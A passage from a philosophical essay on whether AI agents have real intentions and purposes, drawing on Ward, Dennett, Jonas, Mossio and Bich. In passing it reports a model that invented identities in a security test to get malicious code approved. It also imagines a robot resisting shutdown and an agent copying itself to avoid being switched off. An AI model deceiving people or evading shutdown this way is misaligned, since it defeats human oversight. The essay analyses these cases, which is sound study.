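| The conjecture is settled and the librarian is pleased | 12 | Yes |
| All three | 12 | Yes |

No single outcome is enough to make tidying as good as testing. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that are enough together, none of which can be left out. Here the set is settling the conjecture and pleasing the librarian, so the agent intended both. It didn't intend to warm the room, because those two outcomes are enough without it.

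However, the result depends on the alternatives. If tidying were worth 4.5, guaranteeing only that the conjecture would be settled would raise its value to 9.5. Settling the conjecture would then be enough by itself, so if tidying were the only alternative, the agent would no longer count as intending to please the librarian, even though it values her pleasure as much as before. A reason for doing one thing rather than another does depend on what the other thing is, so this isn't absurd, but an investigator has to say which alternatives she is comparing.

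The definition also counts the necessary means to an end as intended. In one example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Fourie describes a real case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented several identities during a cybersecurity test and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Under the definition, the model intended to get the approval if it would have stopped once approval was certain. That would not show whether approval, or anything else in the test, was a final end for it.

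Applying the definition directly requires knowing an agent's utilities and beliefs. Louis's running over the pedestrian wasn't an intentional killing, for example, because he didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. A version of the CoinRun agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end of the level when the researchers put a coin right in front of it. The original agent kept going, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

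Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy whatever the investigator changes, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so. No real agent meets this standard. They acknowledge that the behavioural version is also very permissive. By this test, a thermostat intends a room to be warm, because it leaves the heating off if a fire keeps the room warm. They suggest that talk of intentions becomes more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

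It is also hard to infer a language model's intentions from changes in its behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what it was translating, because it named the explosive in English, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. These explanations are more likely than the naive one, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive and stopped because the user was now certain to know how.

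An investigator usually has to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed, and her wording may affect the model in other ways. If she tells the library's agent in a note that someone has settled the conjecture, the agent may stop only because it takes any note about its project as a hint to do something else. She could control for this by telling other copies of the agent, in a note of the same length and tone, that someone has tried to settle the conjecture and failed.

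### Prediction, representation and role-play

Interpretationists such as Dennett, who hold the behavioural reading, think a test of this general kind is enough. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that language models can make up a new name for something and then use it to refer to that thing, whereas a photocopier can print a name only if it was on the original. They argue that it's easier to explain a model's use of a new name by supposing that it has beliefs and intentions than by describing the details of its network. They conclude only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have intentions.

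*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents that seem to have a richer mental life. In 2023 researchers built a simulated town of language-model agents and gave each one a written description. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents consult their goals when they decide whether to pay attention to something new. An interpretationist can say that this agent wants to hold a party, even though a researcher wrote that goal, because supposing so helps us predict what it will do.

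Representational realists hold the structural reading, so they also look for stable inner states that represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have such states. They cite Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers trained a program called a probe to determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another experiment, the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, and the model still did equally well in games that began with that move.

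This is good evidence that the model represents the board, but it isn't evidence that the model wants to win. A map can show every road to Edinburgh without anyone intending to go there. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. They find suggestive evidence of these dispositions in studies of language models playing strategy games, but they think the question is still open. A realist would have to find a state in the library's agent that works like the shopper's list. That state would represent the outcome in which the conjecture is settled, rule out projects that conflict with it, and make the agent correct its actions when they don't fit the outcome.

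Joseph Keshet, an engineer, thinks nobody will find such a state in today's language models. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), he argues that the kind of agency that makes someone responsible requires commitments that the agent recognises as its own. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another conversation, with no capacity to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Unstable rankings of outcomes, like those Chawla and colleagues found, could support the same objection.

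Inconsistency between conversations is a reason to doubt that the network has one set of intentions across all of them, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one copy of the library's agent, with one record, has an intention that lasts from Monday to Friday. A barrister, similarly, may argue for opposite principles in two trials and fully intend to win both. If the agent contradicted itself within that week, there would be more reason to doubt that it had a lasting intention.

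Keshet also argues that models which reason at length before answering don't deliberate, because they still produce text from statistical patterns and pick between answers by likelihood, consistency or some outside score. This describes the mechanism fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the models deliberate. A physiologist could describe a woman's decision to go to Edinburgh entirely in terms of nerve cells, and she would still have decided. Keshet would reply that, unlike the woman's thoughts, which mean something to her, the model's states mean something only to us.

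Another worry is that a chatbot may only be role-playing. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and two colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with the guessing game Twenty Questions. A person who agrees to think of an object has one in mind from the start. A chatbot may answer all the questions and then say it was thinking of a mouse, but if the user has it generate the last answer again, it may say a hamster. Both fit its earlier answers. The chatbot was playing the part of someone who had thought of an object, but it had not settled on one.

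This is a serious problem for the idea that a chatbot's statements express settled plans, but less so for an agent that writes things down. If the chatbot had first written "mouse" in a private note, and its answers had depended on that note, it would have been committed to "mouse" in the way the game requires. The library's agent can use its log for the same purpose.

Even if the agent is playing the part of a curious mathematician, that doesn't rule out its having real intentions. An actor who says on stage that he will kill the king doesn't intend to kill anyone, but we know this partly because he never does it, and because he has other intentions, such as giving a good performance. The library's agent really does spend the week testing primes, and it may have no other intentions behind the part. An impostor who plays a surgeon and takes out somebody's appendix intends to take it out.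 But the intention may depend on the part. If changing "curious" to "orderly" in the agent's instructions always makes it act like a filing clerk instead of a mathematician, we should attribute the intention to the network together with its instructions, not to the network alone.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* denies that language models have even implicit intentions. It responds to Mandelkern and Linzen, who see no clear argument for or against models having "lightweight" intentions about their use of language. The paper replies that a general intention might determine which language someone is speaking, but speakers also need specific intentions to settle ambiguities. If a man says he is going to the bank, only a specific intention makes "bank" mean the side of a river rather than the place where he keeps his money.

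An agent's actions may help show what it intends by its words. If an agent writes "check the bank" and then opens a map of the river, corrects a librarian who sends it financial records, and stops when it has found the right stretch of water, we have some reason to think it meant the riverbank. A chatbot that only produces a sentence gives us no such evidence.

### Degrees of agency

These disputes are partly about how much we should require of an agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions (goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality) instead of setting a single threshold. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Dung uses "intentionality" to mean the ability to act for reasons, which is closer to intention than to Searle's "aboutness".

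A system can score well on the other four dimensions without acting for reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Beliefs must be able to combine with different goals. A thermostat's reading can only switch the heating on or off. But if the library's agent discovers that its computer runs faster at night, it should be able to use this for testing primes, tidying records or anything else.

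The reflection requirement is harder to test. The agent can easily write that it has been polishing its programs for no good reason, because sentences like that are common in its training text. The sentence is evidence of reflection only if writing it changes what the agent does, and if the agent writes it less readily when the polishing was worthwhile. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without such reflection. Young children seem to, which is a reason to be cautious about requiring it of machines.

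Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up agency: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents, so a system could have all seven without being able to judge its own reasons. An engineer who shows that a system is an agent in this sense has shown that it can pursue a goal flexibly, but has not answered Bratman's question about commitment or Dung's about reflection.

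Fourie sorts agents by kind instead of by degree. An agent may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. In this scheme, intention is central to moral agency, whereas legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent. He calls the idea that an individual AI system could be a legal agent controversial, but wants to keep that question separate from the moral one.

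The law can also attribute an intention without deciding whether anyone really had it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. They cite an American case from 1954 in which a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Gervais and Nay would similarly let courts treat some of an AI system's conduct as intentional and hold the people or companies behind it responsible, without claiming that the system has a mind.

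### Derived and original purposes

Searle and Keshet would say that all this evidence concerns only derived purposes. In Keshet's view, a thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake like that of a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't. By the same argument, if the agent's symbols are about prime numbers only because people interpret them that way, the agent has no aim concerning primes until someone interprets it as having one.

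Dennett answered this kind of argument with the example of a vending machine. An American company builds a drinks machine that enters an internal state, Q, whenever someone inserts a quarter. It also enters Q if someone inserts a metal disc of the right size and weight, which we would call an error. Then someone moves the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, has the same effect. State Q might now be a mistake about American quarters or a correct detection of Panamanian ones.

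Nothing inside the machine determines whether it is detecting quarter-balboas correctly or mistaking them for quarters. It is correct if its new owners chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, but mistaken if someone sent it to Panama as a prank. Searle could agree with this, since the machine's purpose comes from the people who use it. But Dennett thinks our own meanings also depend on something outside us. In his view, what a frog's eye or a human thought is about depends on what natural selection favoured it for, and no deeper fact inside the head fixes its meaning.

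In a second story, Dennett imagines a man who wants to stay frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect his capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots for hundreds of years, so the man designs it to form its own plans, some of which may not serve him at all. On Searle's view, the robot's purposes are only derived from the man's. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if serving as a survival machine makes the robot's purposes derived, ours are derived too. He concludes that derived purposes can be as real as any purposes can be.

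The obvious objection to Dennett's comparison with evolution is that neither natural selection nor genes have purposes to pass on, whereas the man wanted to survive. If a derived purpose is one that a thing has only because a maker or user gave it that purpose, then ours aren't derived, since nobody gave them to us. The comparison therefore doesn't show that human purposes are derived in the same sense as a hammer's.

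It does give us reason to doubt the word "only". The robot's builder explains how it came to have goals, but if he died in his capsule, we would still need to mention those goals to explain why the robot was crossing a desert to reach fuel. We could change the vending machine's purpose by moving it or using it differently, but it would be much harder to change what the library's agent is doing in this way. The agent tests whether numbers divide evenly, checks its results for errors and rejects numbers that aren't prime. A new owner could announce that its symbols stood for Panamanian coins, but almost nothing it did would make sense under that interpretation. This shows that people's interpretations explain less of the agent's behaviour than of the vending machine's. It doesn't refute Searle, who thinks that rule-governed symbols have no meaning of their own, however complicated the rules.

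A language model's words might also mean something without the model intending anything by them. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that the designers' intentions can give a model's statements a derived meaning and make them true or false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal by Grindrod, which uses Ruth Millikan's theory of language, that a model's words are about things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. This leaves open whether the model uses the mapping intentionally. On both views, the log entry can be a true statement about primes even if the agent has no intentions about them.

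### Whether an intention must be conscious

Philosophers have connected machine purposes with consciousness since at least 1973, when Richmond Campbell and Alexander Rosenberg published *Action, Purpose, and Consciousness Among the Computers*. According to Fourie, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez argues in a more recent dispute about companies that only individual persons literally have intentions, because each has a conscious mind to hold them. On his view, we can speak as if a company intended to open a factory, but only as an analogy or a legal convenience. If Velasquez is right, an unconscious machine has intentions only in the same "as-if" sense.

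People have many intentions they aren't conscious of at the time. The woman who is going to Edinburgh still intends to go while asleep, and a man deep in conversation can intentionally change gear without noticing. A defender of the view can reply that such intentions must at least be *available* to consciousness. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* similarly says that a speaker may be unable to put an implicit intention into words, but that it isn't wholly inaccessible to consciousness the way digestion is.

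This reply protects the view from the obvious counterexamples, but it makes consciousness less important. The sleeping woman's intention has already led her to turn down a dinner and buy a ticket, and it will get her out of bed at six. It can have these effects whether or not she is thinking about it. We need some reason to believe that a state with exactly the same effects, but which could never become conscious, would not be an intention.

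Sleepwalking doesn't clearly show that intentions require consciousness. Most of us would say that a man who cooks eggs in his sleep didn't intend to cook, even though he goes through a complicated series of actions. But a sleepwalker usually differs from a waking cook in more than consciousness. He may not notice that the pan is empty, and he may not stop if someone tells him that the eggs are for tomorrow. To show that he lacks intentions because he lacks consciousness, we would need a sleepwalker who responded to reasons as well as he does when awake. It is much less clear that we would deny that such a sleepwalker had intentions.

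Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness, for two reasons. Consciousness is very hard to investigate, so including it would make agency just as hard. Keeping the two apart also lets us use agency to explain how animals or machines differ in ways unrelated to experience. These are good reasons to organise research this way, but they don't show that unconscious intentions are possible, which Dung says is an open question.

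Consciousness seems to affect what happens when an intention fails. If the woman misses her train, she will be disappointed. If a power cut stops the library's agent on Thursday, and the agent feels nothing, the conjecture stays unsettled and nobody is disappointed. This difference may matter a great deal to whether we owe the agent anything. But the woman is disappointed because she meant to go to Edinburgh, so she must have had the intention before she was disappointed.

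## Whether real purposes require a living, self-maintaining system

When a power cut stops the library's agent, the agent loses nothing that it needs. A plant that can't get water dies. Several philosophers and biologists think this difference explains why a machine's goals can't be its own, however carefully it chooses them. Their argument has two main premises about purposes and one about machines:

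1. A purpose is a system's own only if success or failure matters to that system.
2. Success or failure can matter only to a system that must keep producing itself in order to exist.
3. Present artificial systems don't produce themselves.
4. So the purposes of present artificial systems aren't their own.

The conclusion follows, and few people would dispute the third premise, since no computer makes its own chips. But "matters" can mean either that a system cares about an outcome or that the outcome is good or bad for it. A dry summer is bad for an oak, though the oak presumably cares about nothing. A stamp collector cares a great deal about finding a rare stamp, even though it won't improve his health.

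The first premise is most plausible if "matters" means caring, because a purpose that someone didn't care about at all would hardly be their own. The second is most plausible if the word means being good or bad for the system. The argument fails if the word changes meaning between the premises, so its defenders have to show that only something with needs can care.

### From Kant to Jonas

In 1790 Immanuel Kant compared a watch with a tree. The wheels of a watch exist for the sake of one another, but no wheel makes another, and a watch can't replace a lost part. A tree grows its own leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant called organisms "natural purposes" because their parts produce one another and the whole. Mossio and Bich (2014) explain in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that his account divides the world into physical systems, which have no purpose; artefacts,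 which get their purpose from a designer or user; and organisms, whose purpose comes from within.

Kant thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, because we can't understand them otherwise, but he didn't claim to know that they really have any. His modern followers do claim that organisms have real purposes. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, they accept purposes and mechanisms as parts of a single network of causes, and they give an organism's power to organise itself priority over its apparent design.

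The philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar idea against machines in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). He accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. Feedback explains how a torpedo finds a ship, but it doesn't give the torpedo a stake in finding it. Jonas thought animals have such a stake because they have needs. An organism has to keep going to exist, while a machine still exists when it isn't running.

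The 1943 cybernetic definition says that the "goal" of a device that keeps some quantity steady is the range within which it keeps that quantity. Mossio and Bich make a related objection to this definition, which is that it treats a thermostat's range, which a householder can set to 20 degrees or to 15, the same as the range of temperatures a mouse can survive, which nobody sets.

Jonas's contrast between machines and organisms has exceptions. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, almost completely stop their metabolism for years, and recover when they get wet. In that state a tardigrade is rather like the saved copy of the library's agent. Jonas could reply that the tardigrade must become active again to feed or repair itself. But then the difference is in how the animal lives when it is active, and can't simply be that only machines can stop.

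### A cell and a server

Organisms differ from watches in having what is usually called organisational closure. A system has it if its parts depend on one another for their existence, so that together they keep the whole going. Such a system must still constantly take in matter and energy from outside to rebuild itself.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell maintains itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins must fold into the right shapes and the fats must form membranes, which they can do only if the chemical conditions inside the cell stay within narrow limits. Proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell's metabolism makes these proteins too. If any of the three processes stops for long, the other two will stop as well.

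The server that runs the library's agent is very different:

| | Bacterial cell | Library's server |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the parts | The cell makes them from food | Factories make them |
| Control of internal conditions | Proteins that the cell made | Fans that the manufacturer installed |
| Replacement of worn parts | The cell makes new ones | A technician fits new ones |
| Effect of a year without energy | The cell usually dies and its parts break down | The server gathers dust |

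Mossio and Bich point out that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. A server's parts need one another to run programs, but not to exist.

Mutual dependence alone is too broad a criterion for purpose, because the water cycle meets it. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes give rise to clouds. Each part helps to maintain the others, yet it would be odd to say that rain falls in order to keep the cycle going. Mossio and Bich exclude the cycle by distinguishing the material that flows through a system from the structures that direct the flow, which they call constraints. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Closure requires the constraints to maintain one another. They argue that the water cycle lacks closure because the water only goes through a series of changes, which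 outside conditions are enough to determine.

This distinction also gives a theory of what organs are for. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define a function as an effect that takes part in closure. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. The heart's thumping noise isn't a function because it doesn't help maintain the body.

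Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on artificial life and the philosophy of mind, emphasises that living things are precarious. Each of their processes would run down without support from the others, so the organism always has something to lose. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (2023), Beer and Di Paolo distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate all three with the "glider", a pattern from the Game of Life. In this game, squares on a grid become live or dead depending on the state of their neighbours. A glider is a group of five live squares that recreates its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Other live squares in its path can easily destroy it.

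The glider is a useful toy model because we can see exactly what keeps it going and what would end it. But few people would say that a glider wants to cross the grid, so having a purpose must take more than being fragile and continually re-forming.

### From self-production to purpose

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who did the most to shape this tradition, introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, in the early 1970s for the way a living system continually makes its own components. Yet they denied that such systems have goals. According to Mossio and Bich, Maturana and Varela allowed talk of purposes only as an aid to research. They objected to treating the genome as a program that controls the organism, and they thought evolutionary history explained nothing about how an individual organism works now. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper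 he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have purposes of their own.

His earlier position still matters because it shows that someone can accept every fact about self-production and deny that purposes follow. Mossio and Bich connect self-production to purpose by identifying an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence. The organism's activity helps to produce those conditions, which in turn make the activity possible. This explains how an effect can help explain its own cause without any influence travelling backwards in time. But calling the conditions a goal is a further step, much like Ackoff's step from selecting ends to displaying will.

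In an autocatalytic set of chemicals, the members speed up all the reactions that produce them. For example, substance A might help food molecules turn into B, while B helps them turn into A. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis, or self-production, without being purposeful. If he is right, self-production isn't sufficient for having a purpose.

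The argument about machines requires only that self-production be *necessary* for purpose, so it can survive this objection. But if self-production doesn't make anything matter to the chemicals in a flask, we need to know what makes things matter to a bacterium, and whether a machine could have that without producing itself. Di Paolo's answer is adaptivity, an organism's ability to detect whether its condition is getting better or worse and to act accordingly. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, also considers closure too narrow a basis for purpose. He bases purpose on a living system's ability to maintain itself by controlling its own processes and behaviour, as well as by replacing its parts. Engineers know how to build machines that monitor and control themselves, so a machine could meet the control requirement long before it could replace its own parts.

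### Robots and algorithms

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth (2017) argues that an agent with free will must have more than one option, predict where each would lead using a model of itself, and choose between them by a goal that it generates internally. He thinks none of this would be very hard for a computer. But there must also be a self to do the choosing, which he argues requires organisational closure.

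Although a Mars rover can work far from any engineer, people gathered and processed its materials, assembled it, and wrote its program, including its goal. Farnsworth therefore regards such robots as extensions of ourselves, like very sophisticated hammers. He says the rover and its human design team together seem to meet the closure condition, although the rover alone doesn't.

Farnsworth also measures how deep an agent's will goes by counting its levels of goals. A bacterium swims in search of glucose when the concentration is below a threshold, and tumbles at random for a set time when it isn't. It has one level, because evolution fixed both the threshold and the tumbling time. If it could reset them according to its own plan, it would have two. Farnsworth thinks most vertebrates probably have at least two. But he accepts that the highest goal always comes from chance, natural selection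 or design, and never from the agent's free choice.

That admission weakens his case against the rover. If natural selection can supply an animal's highest goal without making the animal an extension of something else, it isn't clear why an engineer can't do the same for a robot. Farnsworth would answer that the animal builds itself, including the structures that contain its goals. He objects that self-copying programs still need a programmer to make the first copy. But a rabbit needs a mother to make its first cell, and she supplies the materials for some weeks afterwards. The remaining difference is that the rabbit's cells do the building, whereas a rover never builds any part of itself.

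Jaeger grants that an algorithm can select from a range of tasks or objectives without direct human intervention, which is close to what Ackoff required, but he denies that this makes it an agent. People provide its instructions, data and surroundings, so it "always acts on behalf of an agent". In his view, even a large language model has the externally imposed task of completing text, though this task is so general that we may not notice it.

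This conclusion seems hasty. It is hard to say on whose behalf the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Its designers supplied the conditions in which it acquired its goal, but parents do much the same for a child who takes up the drums, and she doesn't always act on their behalf.

Jaeger's second argument is that computers separate software from hardware in a way that cells don't. A program can move to another machine and run as before, but a cell's genes contain instructions for making the proteins that read them. To work, these proteins also have to fold, which depends on conditions throughout the cell and isn't written in the genes. Putting a program in a robot wouldn't make the program and the robot depend on each other in this way.

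He adds that organisms deal with ill-defined problems, while everything an algorithm encounters is already well defined. That claim is less convincing now than in 2023. Choosing a goal for the week is a very ill-defined task, and the agents in the AI Village handled it with some success. His point about cells has held up better, but it only describes how organisms work. A critic can accept it and still ask why a mind that could move to another body would therefore have no purposes.

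### Purposes from a history of selection

A rival theory bases a thing's purpose on its history. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. They also make a noise, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why they are there. Ruth Millikan developed the idea into a theory of "proper functions", in which a trait's function is whatever its ancestors did that led to their being copied. The theory explains malfunction well. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because that is what earlier hearts did that led to their being copied.

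Training by reward looks like such a history. When a behaviour leads to reward, the training procedure makes it more likely, so the trained system behaves as it does partly because of what similar behaviour achieved before. Engineers usually adjust one network repeatedly, while natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce or fail to. But Wright doesn't mention reproduction in his formula, and Millikan allows for functions that arise through learning.

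If training counts, the theory unexpectedly implies that the CoinRun agent was malfunctioning when it ran past a coin. Running to the right survived in training because it led to the coin, so the behaviour was for getting coins. Yet the agent behaved in every way as if its goal was to move right. Frogs raise the same problem, because they snap at small dark pellets as readily as at flies. We can say that the frog's snapping is for catching flies, but we can't infer from this what the frog itself is trying to catch.

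Having a function is also different from having a purpose. A heart has a function but doesn't want anything. A sheepdog's instinct to round up animals exists because breeders selected it, so it has a function in Wright's sense, and that function serves the farmer. The dog also seems to want to round up sheep, and will try it with ducks or children when no farmer is watching. We learn that the dog has this urge from its behavior, though its breeding history explains where the urge came from.

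Mossio and Bich object that selection can act only on organisms that already maintain themselves well enough to survive and reproduce. They conclude that the individual's organisation is the more basic source of purpose. They also object that a theory about a trait's ancestors leaves out what the trait does for the organism now.

Donald Davidson's 1987 example of an accidental duplicate illustrates this. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact copy of Davidson, who is standing nearby. The copy walks to his house and starts writing an article. It has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. On the selection theory, its heart isn't for pumping, and it has no purpose in walking to the house.

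It is hard to believe that the duplicate has no purposes when it will soon be looking for food in the fridge. Millikan accepts this result. She replies that her theory is about what purposes are in the actual world, and needn't match what we would say about freak cases, just as a chemist can tell us that something isn't gold even though we can't tell the difference. But the duplicate's lack of the right history seems less like a difference in chemical composition than like a banknote's not having come from a mint. Learning that the duplicate came from a swamp doesn't change our answer about what it is trying to do.

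On the organisational account, the duplicate has purposes as soon as it exists, because its parts are already maintaining one another. The case therefore favours present organisation over history, but it doesn't show that the organisation must be self-producing. Someone who thinks that having purposes consists in representing goals and acting on them will also say that the duplicate has purposes, and that an accidental copy of the library's agent does too.

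### A robot that repairs itself

Suppose engineers send two robots with identical programs to look for meteorites in a desert. One runs on solar panels and makes all its own parts, including new chips, from ore it digs up. The other does the same search but gets its batteries and spare parts from a weekly lorry.

Defenders of the argument disagree about the first robot. Mossio and Bich say that anything outside biology that achieved closure would have an intrinsic purpose, although they expect that something so complex would be alive, or nearly so. Farnsworth also leaves open the possibility of a synthetic robot with free will. Jaeger would exclude the robot if an ordinary digital computer controlled it, and he predicts that any true artificial general intelligence will come from a biological laboratory.

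The second robot seems to deserve the same description when it is looking for meteorites. Both robots stop searching a barren valley, go around obstacles, and return to a promising site after a storm. It would be strange if only the first were pursuing an end of its own, when the sole difference is where they get their spare parts. A man who depends on dialysis and a feeding tube still has purposes even though other people and machines keep him alive.

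A defender can correctly point out that the man's cells are still producing themselves, but it is doubtful that his purposes depend on this. If doctors gradually replaced his cells with parts that did the same jobs and never wore out, and he kept writing his memoirs throughout, the second premise would imply that at some point the book stopped being his project. The Greeks also had little trouble imagining gods who couldn't die but still wanted things.

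### Dying for a cause

An organism can have purposes of its own that don't serve its survival. For example, a prisoner might go on hunger strike to win better treatment for other prisoners, most of whom she has never met, knowing that it will probably kill her. It would be absurd to say that this purpose isn't her own.

Jaeger mentions such cases in a footnote, where he says that biologists can explain most self-sacrifice by its benefits to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and that suicide is a tragic exception in which people overcome a strong instinct. Farnsworth identifies a purpose by whether an action makes the agent function better than a random action would, and he sets aside repeatedly harmful behaviour as pathological. But there is nothing pathological about the prisoner, and evolutionary benefits to relatives might at most explain why people are capable of sacrifice,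 not what she is refusing food for.

A weaker version of the argument is that a system must maintain itself to have any purposes, even if some of them have nothing to do with maintaining it. On this view, the prisoner can care about the others only because she belongs to a species of vulnerable animals that learned to care about things by needing them. Human caring may well have arisen this way, but that doesn't show that caring can't arise in another way. Once we accept that a purpose can outlast the needs it grew from and even override them, it is harder to see why a purpose has to grow from such needs at all.

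### Avoiding shutdown

Suppose the library's agent learns that a librarian will switch it off on Wednesday, and copies itself to another computer on Tuesday night. This looks like an instinct for survival, and Sekatskaya (2026) includes self-preservation among her criteria for digital agency. On the argument from self-maintenance, however, the copying is very weak evidence that the agent has real purposes, because it would only be avoiding an interruption while people went on making and repairing the machines it runs on. Switching it off would not destroy it either, if the library kept a saved copy.

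The agent may also be copying itself to protect its project. An investigator can test this by settling the conjecture on Monday and seeing whether the agent still copies itself. If it doesn't, it was trying to keep running only to finish the project. If it does, it may value staying in operation as an end in itself, or it may be imitating the many stories in which a computer refuses to be switched off. None of Szeider's agents tried to keep running after their last cycle, so an agent can pursue a project without showing any wish to stay in operation.

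An agent that paid for its own computing would be a harder case. It might sell translations and use the money to rent the computers it runs on. Its activity would then help maintain the conditions it depends on, which is the circle that Mossio and Bich describe. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) fell short of this because they couldn't sustain themselves without an outside allowance. Even a successful agent would buy its repairs rather than make them. People buy most of their food too, but their bodies turn it into their own tissue.

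### Caring without needs

Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, reject the second premise. On their view, an outcome matters to a system if the system notices failure, works to correct it, gives up other things to succeed, and changes its later behaviour in response. The system needn't be at any risk. List's conditions for free will don't mention life, and neither do the seven capacities Chai and Railton use to describe agency.

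Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that this sets too low a standard for caring. A thermostat corrects its errors, but the temperature doesn't matter to it. The functionalist has to say that the thermostat does too little, since it has nothing to give up and no other way to warm the room. The library's agent does more if it spends half its computing time recovering lost results when it could have been writing a story, but it isn't obvious how much is enough. The argument from self-maintenance at least offers a definite line, but the line seems to be in the wrong place, because it groups the prisoner's sacrifice with a bacterium's hunger for sugar and separates both from anything a machine could do.

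Researchers in artificial life have tried to bring machines closer to that line. Guckelsberger and Salge propose that an artificial agent should value its own "empowerment", a measure of how much its actions can affect what it will later perceive. In a simple world without chance, we can calculate it as

empowerment = log₂ (number of different situations the agent's actions can lead to)

Suppose a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the middle of a room it can reach five squares, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery it can reach only the square it is on, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that looked far enough ahead and tried to keep its empowerment high would leave corners and recharge in time, even without being rewarded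 for either.

Guckelsberger and Salge call this a truly intrinsic value function, because what the robot values depends on its own body. If an engineer gave it an arm, it would start to value places with things to pick up. The engineer still decided that it should value empowerment, but no animal decided to feel hunger either. A more serious difficulty is that the robot could follow the rule with factory-made batteries. So if empowerment does give a robot values of its own, the robot can have them without producing itself, and the second premise is false.

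In 2003, Di Paolo suggested looking for self-maintenance in behaviour instead, because it is so hard to build a machine that produces its own body. A habit such as an evening walk lasts because someone keeps it up, and fades if she stops. Researchers have since built simulated robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves in a similar way. This idea could also explain the prisoner, who may be starving her body to preserve a way of life.

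Some projects of language-model agents are precarious in this sense. On Cloos and colleagues' simulated island, an agent's notes kept its project going from one hour to the next, and working on the project produced more notes. If the agent had stopped writing, the project would probably have ended within the hour. But the agent's neural network would have lasted whatever the agent did, and could have started on something else, so losing the project is much more like forgetting a hobby than like starving.
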